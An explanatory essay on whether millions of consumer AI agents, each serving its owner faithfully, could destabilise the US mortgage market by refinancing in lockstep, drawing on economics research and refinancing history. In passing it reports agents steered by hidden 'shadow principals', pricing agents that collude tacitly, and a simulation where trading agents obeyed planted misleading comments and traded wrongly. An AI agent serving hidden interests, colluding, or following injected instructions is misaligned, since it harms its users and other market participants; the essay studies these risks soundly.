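# When millions of individually rational AI agents act in lockstep

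## The claim, and the mortgage and bond terms it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as applying for a loan or moving money, rather than only giving advice. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage might ask such an agent to keep watching mortgage rates and, when they fall far enough, replace the old loan with a cheaper one. Suppose the homeowner owes $400,000 over 30 years at 7.4 per cent, which costs about $2,770 a month. If rates fall to 6.4 per cent, a new loan of the same size and length costs about $2,500 a month. If the switch costs $8,000 in fees, the savings cover them in about two and a half years. The agent is right to switch if the household expects to stay longer than that.

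Suppose that ten million households in the same position have such an agent, and that all the agents see the same fall in rates on the same morning. Each agent does the same sum and gets the right answer for its own household. Together they ask lenders for $4 trillion of new loans and repay $4 trillion to the investors who financed the old ones, which is enough to move the mortgage market. The question is whether agents that each serve one person well can destabilise a market by acting in lockstep, and if so, who should prevent it and how. Agents act in lockstep when they make the same move at about the same time, without any agreement, because they respond alike to a signal they all see.

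The case for answering yes leans on the history of American mortgages, and it borrows its vocabulary from economics and from the bond market.

### Agents, principals and delegation

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as an estate agent does for a seller, and to delegate is to hand over all or part of a decision. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies these terms to software. Its AI agents perceive, reason and act for human principals, and the principal is whoever deploys the agent, whether a consumer or a firm. People want such agents for the results, not for the pleasure of using them. They delegate either because the agent decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, perhaps even a little worse, with much less effort on their part.

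Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets where the stakes are high, comparing options is laborious and one side trades far more often than the other. Home buying is one of their examples, since a household buys perhaps once a decade and deals with professionals who do it every day. They also expect delegation to be easier when the principal's wishes are simple, as with a home seller who cares mainly about price and speed, rather than a buyer who cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. Refinancing, or replacing one mortgage with another, looks more like selling in this respect, because the household is keeping the same house and wants to pay less for it. By this reasoning, refinancing is a natural early task for an agent, although the agent still has to know how long the household means to stay and how much cash it can spare for fees.

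The argument about lockstep assumes that each agent faithfully serves its principal. This excludes the standard worry about delegation, which is that the agent will serve somebody else. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals": developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests shape what an agent does while the user believes that it works for the user alone. An example would be an agent that steered borrowers towards a lender with which its developer had a deal. In the lockstep argument, each agent's choice is individually rational, meaning best for the principal, given prices and what everyone else is doing. That last condition matters most, because an agent can be right to take the mortgage rate as given for one household even though the rate may depend on what ten million such agents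 do.

Shahidi and colleagues write that adopting agents may be rational for every consumer and every firm, yet the overall outcome may still be worse than it could have been. They list several conditions that make this likely, including imperfect alignment, unequal information and externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. Of these, the lockstep argument requires only externalities.

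### What consumer agents could do by December 2026

Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 in *Introducing Muse* (2026), and at first offered it only to adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's description of an agent that can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse draws up its own plan for a task and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while a separate agent called Sentinel checks that it does nothing the user has not approved.

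On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that this took a month and a half. Having an account does not necessarily mean using Muse regularly, though. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal figures from a few weeks after the launch showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

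OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, arrived in September for subscribers who paid $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company opened them on 2 December to its $20 plan and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they can start tasks unprompted. Two of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* resemble refinancing. In one, the agent catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In the other, it notices that a television bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A mortgage is a much larger bill, but the task is similar. Such tasks are also getting cheaper to run. According to Forlini,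 OpenAI told reporters that one of its November models handles the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what an earlier model cost.

OpenAI added payments later and more cautiously. On 13 November, it gave Dots a way to pay without seeing the user's card details and required a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*), although OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. By 2 December, American subscribers to the $20 plan also had the wallet, and Dots could sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

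Most banks require customers to log in themselves, and a customer who gives an agent a password breaks that rule. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Many banks could not tell whether an agent in an account was following its user's instructions. Most had allowed, or were moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not move money. Demand for more than that may still be small. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) that his firm blocked few agents each day because "people aren't using it in that way in their financial life".

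The homeowner's agent in the opening example is therefore not yet an ordinary product. Most of its parts exist, but approval steps and the banks' rules still prevent it from completing a refinancing without its owner. The approval step may do little to slow it, since the owner may only have to tap "yes" on an application that the agent has found, priced and filled in. Lenders are automating their own side as well. A bulletin of 19 October from the trade site Mortgage News Daily noted with approval that some banks were keeping Muse out of customers' accounts, but it also promoted an interview about automating mortgage lending from document review to loan approval.

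### Mortgages, mortgage bonds and hedging

The typical American home loan has a fixed interest rate and runs for 30 years. The borrower pays the same amount each month, which covers the interest due and repays some of the debt. Repaying the loan before it is due, whether by refinancing, selling the house or using savings, is called prepayment. Most American home loans allow it without penalty.

This right favours the borrower, who can refinance if rates fall and keep the existing rate if they rise, when the lender cannot ask for more. On 19 October 2026 Mortgage News Daily put the average 30-year fixed rate at 7.40 per cent. A household that borrowed at 4 per cent some years ago has no reason to refinance at that rate, but one that borrows at 7.40 per cent today will have a reason once rates fall far enough for the savings to cover the fees.

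Lenders usually sell these loans into pools. The pools back bonds called mortgage-backed securities (MBS), which pass the borrowers' payments on to investors such as banks, insurers and funds. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or Ginnie Mae, which the US government owns or controls, guarantees the payments on most of these bonds if borrowers default. But investors still don't know when they will be repaid. When a household refinances, the new lender pays off the old loan, and the money passes through the pool to investors. This tends to happen just after rates have fallen, when investors can only lend the money out again at a lower rate.

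Bond investors measure their exposure to interest rates by duration, the approximate percentage fall in a bond's price when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The price falls because the bond's payments are fixed while new bonds pay more, and it falls further the longer investors have to wait for their money. A fund that holds $100 million of mortgage bonds with a duration of four would lose about $4 million if rates rose by one percentage point, and would lose or gain about $2 million if they rose or fell by half a point. Four is a realistic figure. In the same bulletin, Mortgage News Daily showed that the price of a standard 30-year mortgage bond had fallen 0.23 to 98.72, while the yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen 0.058 of a percentage point. At that rate, a full-point rise would lower the bond's price by about 4 per cent, though a single day's prices give only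 a rough estimate.

A fund that does not want all of this exposure can hedge by trading other bonds or contracts to keep the portfolio's exposure to interest rates near a target. If the fund in the example wants to lose no more than $2 million per percentage point, it can sell enough futures on government bonds (contracts to deliver the bonds later at a price agreed now) to gain $2 million when rates rise by a point. The hedge would then need little adjustment for an ordinary bond, but a mortgage bond's duration shrinks when rates fall and borrowers prepay, and grows when rates rise and borrowers keep their existing loans. Traders call this property negative convexity. Because of it, hedgers have to trade again after every sizeable move in rates.

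### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument can be set out as follows.

1. Refinancing that is right for each household comes in waves.
2. Investors' hedging turns those waves into larger moves in interest rates.
3. AI agents would make households respond more often and faster.
4. AI agents would respond more alike than people do.
5. Making each agent serve its principal better does not remove the problem.

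The conclusion is that somebody must design or oversee the population of agents as a whole, because examining agents one at a time will miss the trouble.

The premises about refinancing waves and hedging concern existing markets, and decades of data bear on them. Hedging makes a refinancing wave destabilizing. When rates fall, investors who hedge buy government bonds to restore their exposure, which pushes rates down further and makes refinancing worthwhile for more households. If investors didn't hedge, a wave would keep lenders busy and return investors' cash early, but interest rates would end up roughly where they would have been anyway.

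The claim includes two separate projections about AI agents, that they will act quickly and that they will act alike. They are expected to act quickly because monitoring takes them almost no effort. Shahidi and colleagues argue that more tasks become worth doing when they take less effort, and that agents can monitor a task for much longer than a person would. A household that would have missed a good rate, or noticed it three months late, then acts in the same week as everyone else. But fast agents need not be similar. If they followed different rules, they would act promptly at different mortgage rates, and the wave would spread out.

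The argument that agents will act alike starts from how few companies make the underlying models. Some agent providers build their own models and others adapt someone else's, as Shahidi and colleagues note. If owning the model proves essential, the market for agents will be about as concentrated as the market for models. Stocker and Lehr add that individual users can do little to customise an agent beyond the wording of their requests. But two households with different loans and plans should get different answers even from the same model, so the argument needs evidence about what agents decide, not only about who built them.

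The last premise implies that giving agents better judgment, the aim of much work on AI agents, would not prevent the wave. A better agent calculates the saving more accurately and acts on it sooner, so it joins the wave more reliably. An agent that held back for the sake of the market would cost its principal about $270 a month and, with millions of others going ahead, would change nothing. This premise can be disputed. A very good agent might foresee the crowd and wait, perhaps because swamped lenders raise their prices or because it expects rates to fall further. Self-interested agents would then act at different times without any outside help. The premise holds only if such private reasons to wait are weaker than the reasons to act now.

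Even if all five premises are true, the choice of remedy remains open. Developers could build agents differently, the market's rules could change, or a supervisor could monitor what agents do in aggregate. Any remedy also has drawbacks. In the opening example, the ten million households together save about $32 billion a year before fees, mostly at the expense of the investors who held their old loans, and a measure that slows the agents down reduces that saving for the households.

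## What it means for agents to act in lockstep

Agents in lockstep act together without any agreement because they respond in the same way to a shared trigger, such as a fall in mortgage rates. How close in time their actions must be depends on the market. Mortgage lenders usually take weeks to process a loan, so a million applications spread over a week are practically simultaneous for them, but a week is a long time in share trading.

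Crowds also move in the same direction because of imitation, collusion, panic or a shared mistake. An observer who sees only the crowd may not be able to tell these apart from lockstep. But the members' reasons for moving are different in each case, and so is what would stop them.

### Imitation, collusion, panic and shared mistakes

Imitation, which economists call herding, requires people to watch each other. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if learning what others decided reverses her own decision. They imagine investors who choose one after another, each with a private hint about whether an investment is good. The first follows her own hint. If the first two both invest, the third concludes that their hints together outweigh hers, and she invests even if her own hint was bad. Everyone after her is in the same position,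 so they all invest regardless of their own hints. When each hint is right 55 per cent of the time, the crowd ends up wrong about 43 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the 45 per cent for an investor acting alone.

A refinancing agent does not herd in this sense, because it would apply for the 6.4 per cent loan even if no other household did. Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for cases like this, where people with similar problems and similar information make similar decisions. Their example is investors who sell shares after interest rates rise. Researchers can seldom tell from trading records which kind of herding occurred. The New York Fed (2015) noted that earlier researchers had interpreted clusters of trades as herding, although the traders might only have reacted to the same public announcement.

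Public debate also uses "herding" for both imitation and lockstep. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes a warning from Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could promote herding among people "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". Gensler was describing lockstep. The difference matters because a little new information can end a wave of imitation, in which people are guessing at what others know. New information would not stop refinancing agents, because they already have the information they need.

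Colluding sellers keep prices high because each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes pricing agents that each learn from experience that competitors match every cut, and so settle at high prices without exchanging a message. Agents in lockstep also act without communicating, but their choices don't depend on how they expect others to react. A colluding seller would cut its price if it were sure that its rivals would not react, whereas a refinancing agent applies for the cheaper loan however other agents react.

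In a case close to the border between lockstep and collusion, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), a US appeals court held that competing hotels did not warrant antitrust scrutiny merely because they had separately licensed the same pricing software and prices had then risen. The court contrasted this with an agreement among hotels to follow the software's prices, which would undoubtedly break the law. Households that each choose the same AI agent are more like the hotels with separate licences, so laws against cartels may do little about lockstep. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) also shows that collusive prices become harder to sustain as competitors multiply, whereas a lockstep move gets bigger as more agents join.

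In a panic, people act because others are acting, or because they fear that others soon will. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reduce the choice facing an AI trading system after a shock to running or staying. A system that runs must do so quickly, since the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Suppose two savers empty their accounts at the same bank on the same morning. One has found a better interest rate elsewhere and would have left even if she were the bank's only customer. The other has heard that people are leaving and fears that the bank will run out of money. A government guarantee on deposits would reassure the second saver but make no difference to the first. Lockstep can still turn into panic, because if enough savers leave for a better rate, the others have good reason to worry.

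Shared mistakes overlap with lockstep, as an experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. In a simulated market, AI agents and agents that bought and sold at random traded a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI agents saw the true value, adding more of them kept the price closer to it. In another version, every AI agent also received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI agents trading, the average gap between price and true value then grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time.

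The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result may reflect obedience more than misjudgment. But the experiment still separates agreement from error, because the agents responded alike to both true and false information, and only the false information made the price less accurate. Better information would correct a shared mistake of this kind, but it would not prevent a refinancing wave in which every household's agent is right to refinance.

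### Same rule, different mortgages

Agents that follow the same rule do not necessarily act together. Suppose that a million agents each apply to refinance their owner's loan once the market rate is a full percentage point below the rate the owner pays. If every owner pays 7.4 per cent, all million agents apply when the market rate falls to 6.4 per cent. If the owners' rates are spread evenly between 5.4 and 7.4 per cent, the applications are spread out as the market rate falls from 6.4 to 4.4 per cent, with about 50,000 for each tenth of a point.

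Agents with different rules can also act at different market rates even when the owners' mortgages are identical. If every owner pays 7.4 per cent, an agent that waits for a gap of half a point will act when the market rate falls to 6.9 per cent, and one that waits for a point and a half will act at 5.9 per cent. How closely the agents act in lockstep depends on how tightly these trigger points are bunched, which depends on both the agents' rules and the owners' circumstances.

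Spreading out the trigger points helps less when the shock is large. In the example with varied mortgages, a sudden fall in the market rate from 6.4 to 5.4 per cent would set off half a million applications at once, even though the households' loans may all be different.

Agents can also move in the same direction at different times. The ten million households with $4 trillion of loans might all decide to refinance after the same fall in rates. If they all did so within a week, lenders and investors would have to handle about $570 billion a day. If they spread out over a year, it would be about $11 billion a day. The households would end up with the same loans either way, though the slower ones would miss some savings, and lenders and investors would have far more time to raise the money.

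Agents can start acting at the same time even if their judgments don't become more alike. Shin (2005) gives an example from banking. Mark-to-market accounting records assets at their current prices, so price changes show up immediately on every bank's balance sheet and banks adjust at the same time. Agents that all checked lenders' rates at nine each morning would have a similar problem, whatever rules they then applied.

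### Why large numbers do not cure correlation

A million separate decisions do not average out if they are even weakly related. Insurers can rely on averaging when they insure a million cars because one driver's accident has little to do with another's.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let N be the number of agents and s² the variance of each agent's decision, which measures how widely it varies around its own average. Let r be the correlation between any two decisions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the sum is s² for each agent plus r s² for each ordered pair of different agents, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

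variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r does not, so the variance never falls below r s². If M agents decided independently, the variance of their average would be s²/M. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for M gives the effective number of decision-makers, which is the number of independent deciders whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated population:

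effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

For a million agents with a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is about 100. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Adding agents barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/r. Ten million agents with a correlation of 0.01 still amount to about 100.

The table below applies the formula to a million households that each have a 1 per cent chance of refinancing in a given month, for an average of 10,000 refinancings a month. The typical swing is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), converted into a number of households.

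| Correlation between households | Effective number of decision-makers | Typical swing around 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | about 9,900 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 70,000 |

In this example, even a correlation of 0.01 can mean that no household refinances in half of all months and 2 per cent do in the other half. A correlation of about 0.5 would result if half of all households refinanced in one month out of fifty and none did in the other forty-nine. Both patterns have the same long-run average, so a lender who knew only that average could not tell them apart.

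The formula treats r as fixed, but it can vary among real agents. Their decisions may be almost unrelated while rates drift, then nearly identical on the day that rates drop sharply. An estimate of r from quiet months would then overstate the number of independent deciders on that day, when the number matters most.

Ross and colleagues use the same formula for trading agents and found that the correlation among leading models was clearly above zero. They apply the formula only to the part of each agent's trading that does not push the price towards true value, because they don't object to agents being right together. A developer can learn a lot about an agent's decisions by testing it alone, but can't measure r that way, because a correlation needs at least two agents. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly argues that the effect of AI on the financial system depends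 less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern their agents.

### When a common move feeds on itself

A large joint move may still be harmless. Much depends on whether the first agents to move give the others more or less reason to follow.

Danielsson and Uthemann call it a strategic complementarity when one player's best action gives others more reason to do the same. Selling in a falling market reinforces itself in this way, because each sale lowers the price and makes waiting riskier for those who have not yet sold. The opposite happens when drivers all take the same short cut and fill it with traffic. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that this kind of congestion rewards agents for acting differently from one another. Taking the short cut should then correct itself, because it becomes less attractive as more drivers do it.

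But a self-correcting move can go wrong if everyone makes it at once. Reid and colleagues imagine a market such as insurance or household energy, with a few main sellers and many AI agents shopping on their users' behalf. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads the seller to raise its price, so the agents all switch to whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller then raises its price too.

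Timing can determine whether agents settle or keep switching, even when they have the same goal and the same skill. Suppose three energy sellers have 300,000 customers each and charge $100 a month. One cuts its price to $98, and its price then rises by $1 for every 100,000 customers it gains. If agents switch one at a time and check the current price first, the price returns to $100 after 200,000 have moved, and the rest have no reason to follow. If all 600,000 agents at the other two sellers switch at once because of the $98 offer, the price rises to $104 and everyone wants to leave again. Agents keep switching in the second case because each acts on a price that the others are about to change.

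Staggering agents' moves helps less when the moves reinforce themselves. Economists often illustrate this with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed so much on its opening day in June 2000 that it closed for more than 18 months. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) explains that when the bridge moved sideways, everyone on it shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further. Strangers who had been walking at random ended up in step without agreeing to. Similar feedback can arise in financial markets when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Danielsson and Shin expect little or no feedback when a trader is small compared with the market, or when active traders hold diverse positions.

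Later research suggests that walking in lockstep did not start the bridge swaying. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed observations from almost 30 bridges and found scant evidence that people had walked in step. The most definitive study they cite estimated that only a fifth of the crowd kept time with the bridge. They argue that people walking at their own pace still push a swaying bridge, on average, slightly further in the direction it is already moving. The swaying grows once there are enough walkers for these small pushes to outweigh the bridge's natural damping. Danielsson and Shin report that this took 156 people in tests on the Millennium Bridge. Any walkers who fell into step did so because the bridge was already moving.

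By analogy, a market can become unstable without lockstep. If traders on average buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, their trades can add up to a growing price swing even if each trader acts at a different time. Diversity then stabilizes the market only if it makes the responses cancel, for example because some traders sell when others buy. Spreading the same response over more days only slows the swing, though this may still be worthwhile because it gives other buyers and sellers time to step in.

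Refinancing has both kinds of feedback. A rush of applications may lead overworked lenders to charge more, which discourages further applications. Hedging by investors, however, pushes rates down, which encourages more applications.

### Moving money or destabilising a market

One could object that this matters little, because refinancing only transfers money from investors to households. Gabaix, Krishnamurthy and Vigneron (2007), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, describe prepayment risk as "a wash in the aggregate" because what investors lose from homeowners' right to repay early, homeowners gain. Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding efficient, although their survey leaves aside bank runs and other cases in which one person's action directly changes what another stands to gain.

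The objection is right about the interest payments. In the opening example they transfer about $32 billion a year, which one may welcome or regret without thinking the market unstable. The objection is not quite right about the fees, which come to $80 billion at $8,000 per household, because much of that money pays for valuations, legal checks and paperwork that use up people's time. Still, that cost doesn't make the market unstable either.

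A transfer can still move prices if the people who lose have to sell. Gabaix and colleagues compare two theories of what happens when a fund has to sell $200 billion of mortgage bonds. In standard theory, the fund can sell to investors from the whole capital market, and the price hardly changes. If only specialists buy mortgage bonds, the price can fall a long way. They found that prepayment risk is priced in a pattern that fits specialists better than widely diversified investors. This makes large price effects from forced sales possible but, as Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge, it is not direct evidence that investors' losses have moved mortgage bond prices.

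Lockstep counts as destabilising, then, only if it has effects beyond the transfer. The joint move must push prices further than the news behind it warrants, or stop the market from working normally, so that people outside the original transactions bear a cost. If investors' reactions to a refinancing wave push rates down by another quarter of a point and the fall later reverses, the wave also affects companies and first-time buyers. Some of them borrow at rates that are too low, while others borrow after the reversal at rates that may be too high.

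A large, fast price move does not by itself meet this standard. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, agents with true information quickly moved the price from 100 towards its true value of 120, which the researchers knew because they had set it. Nobody knows the correct mortgage rate on a given day, so in a real market researchers have to estimate how far rates would have moved if investors had not needed to hedge.

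## Why homeowners refinance in waves

The first premise of the lockstep argument is that households refinance in waves and that each household is right to do so. American records leave little doubt that the waves occur. It is harder to establish that the households in them are doing what is best for themselves, since many refinance too early and many others never refinance even though they would gain from it.

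### When a lower rate is low enough

If the market rate falls to 6 per cent, a household that owes $400,000 at 7 per cent can refinance and save interest at a rate of $4,000 a year, or about $333 in the first month. If refinancing costs $6,000, the household recovers the money in about 18 months.

Most financial advice covers only this break-even calculation. Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson checked 25 leading books and websites for *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing* (2008) and found none that discussed the value of waiting. Waiting has value because a household that refinances today gives up the chance to make the same switch later at a better rate. If the market rate keeps falling to 5.5 per cent, a household that waited pays $6,000 once and cuts its rate by 1.5 percentage points. One that has already moved to 6 per cent must pay another $6,000 to cut its rate by a further half point, and may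 decide that this isn't worth it. But waiting costs $333 a month, and the rate may rise instead.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out the refinancing threshold that balances these considerations, meaning the gap between the borrower's rate and the market rate at which refinancing becomes worthwhile. They assume that mortgage rates are as likely to rise as to fall and that the borrower wants the lowest expected cost, whatever the risk. Leaving taxes aside, the rule has five inputs:

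- C, the cost of refinancing, and L, the amount owed;
- σ, the typical movement in the mortgage rate over a year;
- ρ, the rate at which the household discounts future savings;
- λ, the rate at which the loan shrinks each year for reasons other than refinancing, such as moving house, scheduled repayments and inflation.

The threshold x is the positive solution of

e^(−ψx) + ψx = 1 + ψ(ρ + λ)C/L, where ψ = √(2(ρ + λ))/σ

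Their standard values are 0.0109 for σ, 0.05 for ρ and 0.147 for λ, which includes a 10 per cent chance of moving each year. These make ψ about 57.6. For the household above, C/L is 0.015, the right-hand side is about 1.17, and x is about 0.0112, or 1.12 percentage points. A fall from 7 to 6 per cent is therefore slightly too small, and the household should wait until the rate reaches about 5.9 per cent. The threshold is about 1.2 points for a borrower who deducts mortgage interest from income taxed at 28 per cent, because a lower rate also reduces the deduction.

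Agarwal and colleagues also give an approximation that needs only an ordinary calculator:

x ≈ √(σ(C/L)√(2(ρ + λ)))

The approximation gives 1.01 points here, a little below the exact answer, but it shows more clearly what affects the threshold. The threshold is higher when refinancing costs more or rates are more volatile, and lower when the loan is larger. With the tax deduction, it is 1.18 points for a $500,000 loan and 1.93 points for a $100,000 loan. If refinancing the $500,000 loan cost only $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.45 points.

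A household that wanted only to recover its costs would refinance the $400,000 loan once rates fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Doing this every time is expensive, because each refinancing barely pays for itself. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the expected loss at over $85,000 on a $500,000 mortgage, in present value.

The agents in the opening example also applied too early. With $8,000 in fees, the rule gives a threshold of about 1.3 points, so a careful agent would have waited at 6.4 per cent and applied at about 6.1 per cent. If all the agents were equally careful, the wave would come at a lower rate but be just as large.

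### The curve of prepayment

Households have different thresholds for refinancing, but when the market rate falls by one point, the gap between each borrower's rate and the market rate rises by one point on the same day. Many borrowers also start with similar gaps, because people who borrowed in the same year pay similar rates. *Mortgage Prepayment and Path-Dependent Effects of Monetary Policy* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2018) tracks these gaps in the records of about 180 million American loans from 1992 to 2017. Fewer than 20 per cent of borrowers paid more than the market rate in early 2000, but nearly all did in 2003.

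Berger and colleagues then sorted the loans by rate gap and measured the share that borrowers prepaid each month. That share is low and nearly flat among borrowers who already pay less than the market rate, who prepay mainly because they are moving house or want to borrow more. It climbs steeply as the gap widens from zero to about 0.9 percentage points, then levels off. After allowing for differences between borrowers, they found that about 0.5 per cent of loans prepaid each month when the gap was negative and 2.5 per cent when it was positive. At 2.5 per cent a month, about three-quarters of the loans would still be outstanding a year later.

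If every household followed the threshold rule, the curve would rise more abruptly. Almost nobody would refinance for a gap of half a point, and almost everybody would refinance soon after the gap passed about a point and a half. In practice, some borrowers refinance when the gap is still too small, and even at large gaps the share who refinance stays far below 100%.

Mistakes explain some of the early refinancing. *Why Do Borrowers Make Mortgage Refinancing Mistakes?* (Agarwal, Rosen and Yao, 2016) estimated that 57 per cent of borrowers who refinanced did so suboptimally. Half of all those who refinanced chose the wrong rate, 17 per cent waited too long, and some did both. But refinancing early can be sensible for people who know they seldom check mortgage rates. Berger, Milbradt and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing with Inattention*, show that such borrowers should accept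 a smaller saving when they do check, since they may miss the next opportunity. A household whose AI agent constantly monitors rates could wait for a larger saving.

### Why many households do nothing

The flat top of the curve is the more surprising part, because the savings there are large. In *Failure to Refinance*, Keys, Pope and Pope (2014) examined about a million American fixed-rate mortgages outstanding in December 2010, when the interest rate on a new loan was 4.3 per cent. To leave out people whom lenders would have refused, they kept only borrowers who had good credit scores when they took out the loan, had never paid late and owed less than 90 per cent of the home's value. By the threshold rule, about 20 per cent of the remaining 376,000 should have refinanced but had not. The median household in this group was giving up $160 a month, worth about $11,500 in present value after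 costs and taxes. Two years later, when rates had reached a record low of about 3.35 per cent, 40 per cent of the group still had the same house and loan.

Keys and colleagues could not see borrowers' current incomes or credit scores, so they could not rule out that lenders would have refused some of the 20 per cent. But the share was 19 per cent in the counties with the lowest unemployment and 20.2 per cent in those with the highest. The difference should have been larger if lost income were the main reason.

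The researchers also had evidence from borrowers who were certain to qualify. In 2011, a non-profit lender in Chicago wrote to 446 of its customers offering a cheaper loan. It had already approved them, and they had nothing to pay up front. Yet 84 per cent did not take up the offer, and the median household among them passed up $17,700 of savings over the life of the loan. In 2012, 24 per cent of households took up a similar offer, and in 2013, 13 per cent did. When the researchers telephoned people who had ignored the last offer, 32 answered questions. Up to a quarter had not opened the letter. Of those who had, about a third had meant to call the lender but never got round to it, and another third thought the savings too small. The sample is tiny, but the answers are plausible.

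Denmark provides a nationwide test. Danish homeowners can refinance without a credit check, even if they owe more than the home is worth, as long as they don't borrow more, and they can add the fees to the loan. In *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (2020), Andersen, Campbell and colleagues used official records covering Danish households from 2009 to 2017 and found that about half of the mortgages that passed the threshold were still not refinanced four years later.

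Andersen and colleagues distinguish two obstacles. The first is the trouble of refinancing, which they estimate deterred the average household as much as an extra fee of 10,400 kroner (about $1,600), raising the average threshold from 0.83 to 1.46 points. The second is inattention. In an average quarter, 87 per cent of households were "asleep", meaning that they did not consider refinancing however much they could have saved. These figures depend on the statistical model, since nobody observed what the households were thinking. But an experiment in Ireland supports the emphasis on attention. In *The Last Mile of Monetary Policy*, Byrne, Devine and colleagues worked with a large bank to test messages to 12,000 households, and found that a reminder letter raised the share who refinanced from 8.9 to 15.7 per cent.

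Some U.S. households try to refinance and fail. Calculated Risk (2011), a finance blog, quotes a Federal Reserve study of lending in 2010, when house prices had fallen and lenders had tightened their rules. Borrowers refinanced 4.5 million home loans that year, and the study estimated that they would have refinanced another 2.3 million under earlier conditions. Rates often fall in recessions, when borrowers are also most likely to have lost income or home equity.

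Lenders' capacity also limits the pace. Somebody has to check the borrower's income, value the house and prepare the documents, and a lender cannot hire and train staff in a week, so the queue lengthens in a boom. Even in ordinary times, a new loan comes a month or two after the application, according to Berger and colleagues.

### The waves since 1990

Despite these obstacles, refinancing has varied enormously from year to year. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Chart of the Week June 26, 2023* (2023) put refinancing in 2021 at a record $2.57 trillion. The table compares this with the association's estimates for earlier waves and for two quiet years, 1995 and 2000. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

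| Year | Refinancing | Share of all new mortgage lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $535 billion | 52% |
| 1995 | $145 billion | 23% |
| 1998 | $862 billion | 52% |
| 2000 | $234 billion | 21% |
| 2001 | $1.28 trillion | 57% |
| 2002 | $1.76 trillion | 62% |
| 2003 | $2.53 trillion | 66% |
| 2021 | $2.57 trillion | 58% |

Refinancing grew more than tenfold between 2000 and 2003. The growth came in at least two waves, with a lull between them that the annual totals in the table don't show. A refinancing index in the Federal Reserve's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2006* (2007) rose above 40 in late 2001, fell to about 10 by the middle of 2002 and was close to 60 before the end of that year.

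The 2012 refinancing wave, at more than $1 trillion, was smaller than those of 2003 and 2020. When the pandemic brought record low rates in 2020, homeowners refinanced an estimated $2.6 trillion, more than double the 2019 total (Freddie Mac, 2021). Adjusted for inflation, 2003 remains the largest year, at $4.1 trillion in 2021 dollars, compared with $2.8 trillion in 2021 (Freddie Mac, 2022).

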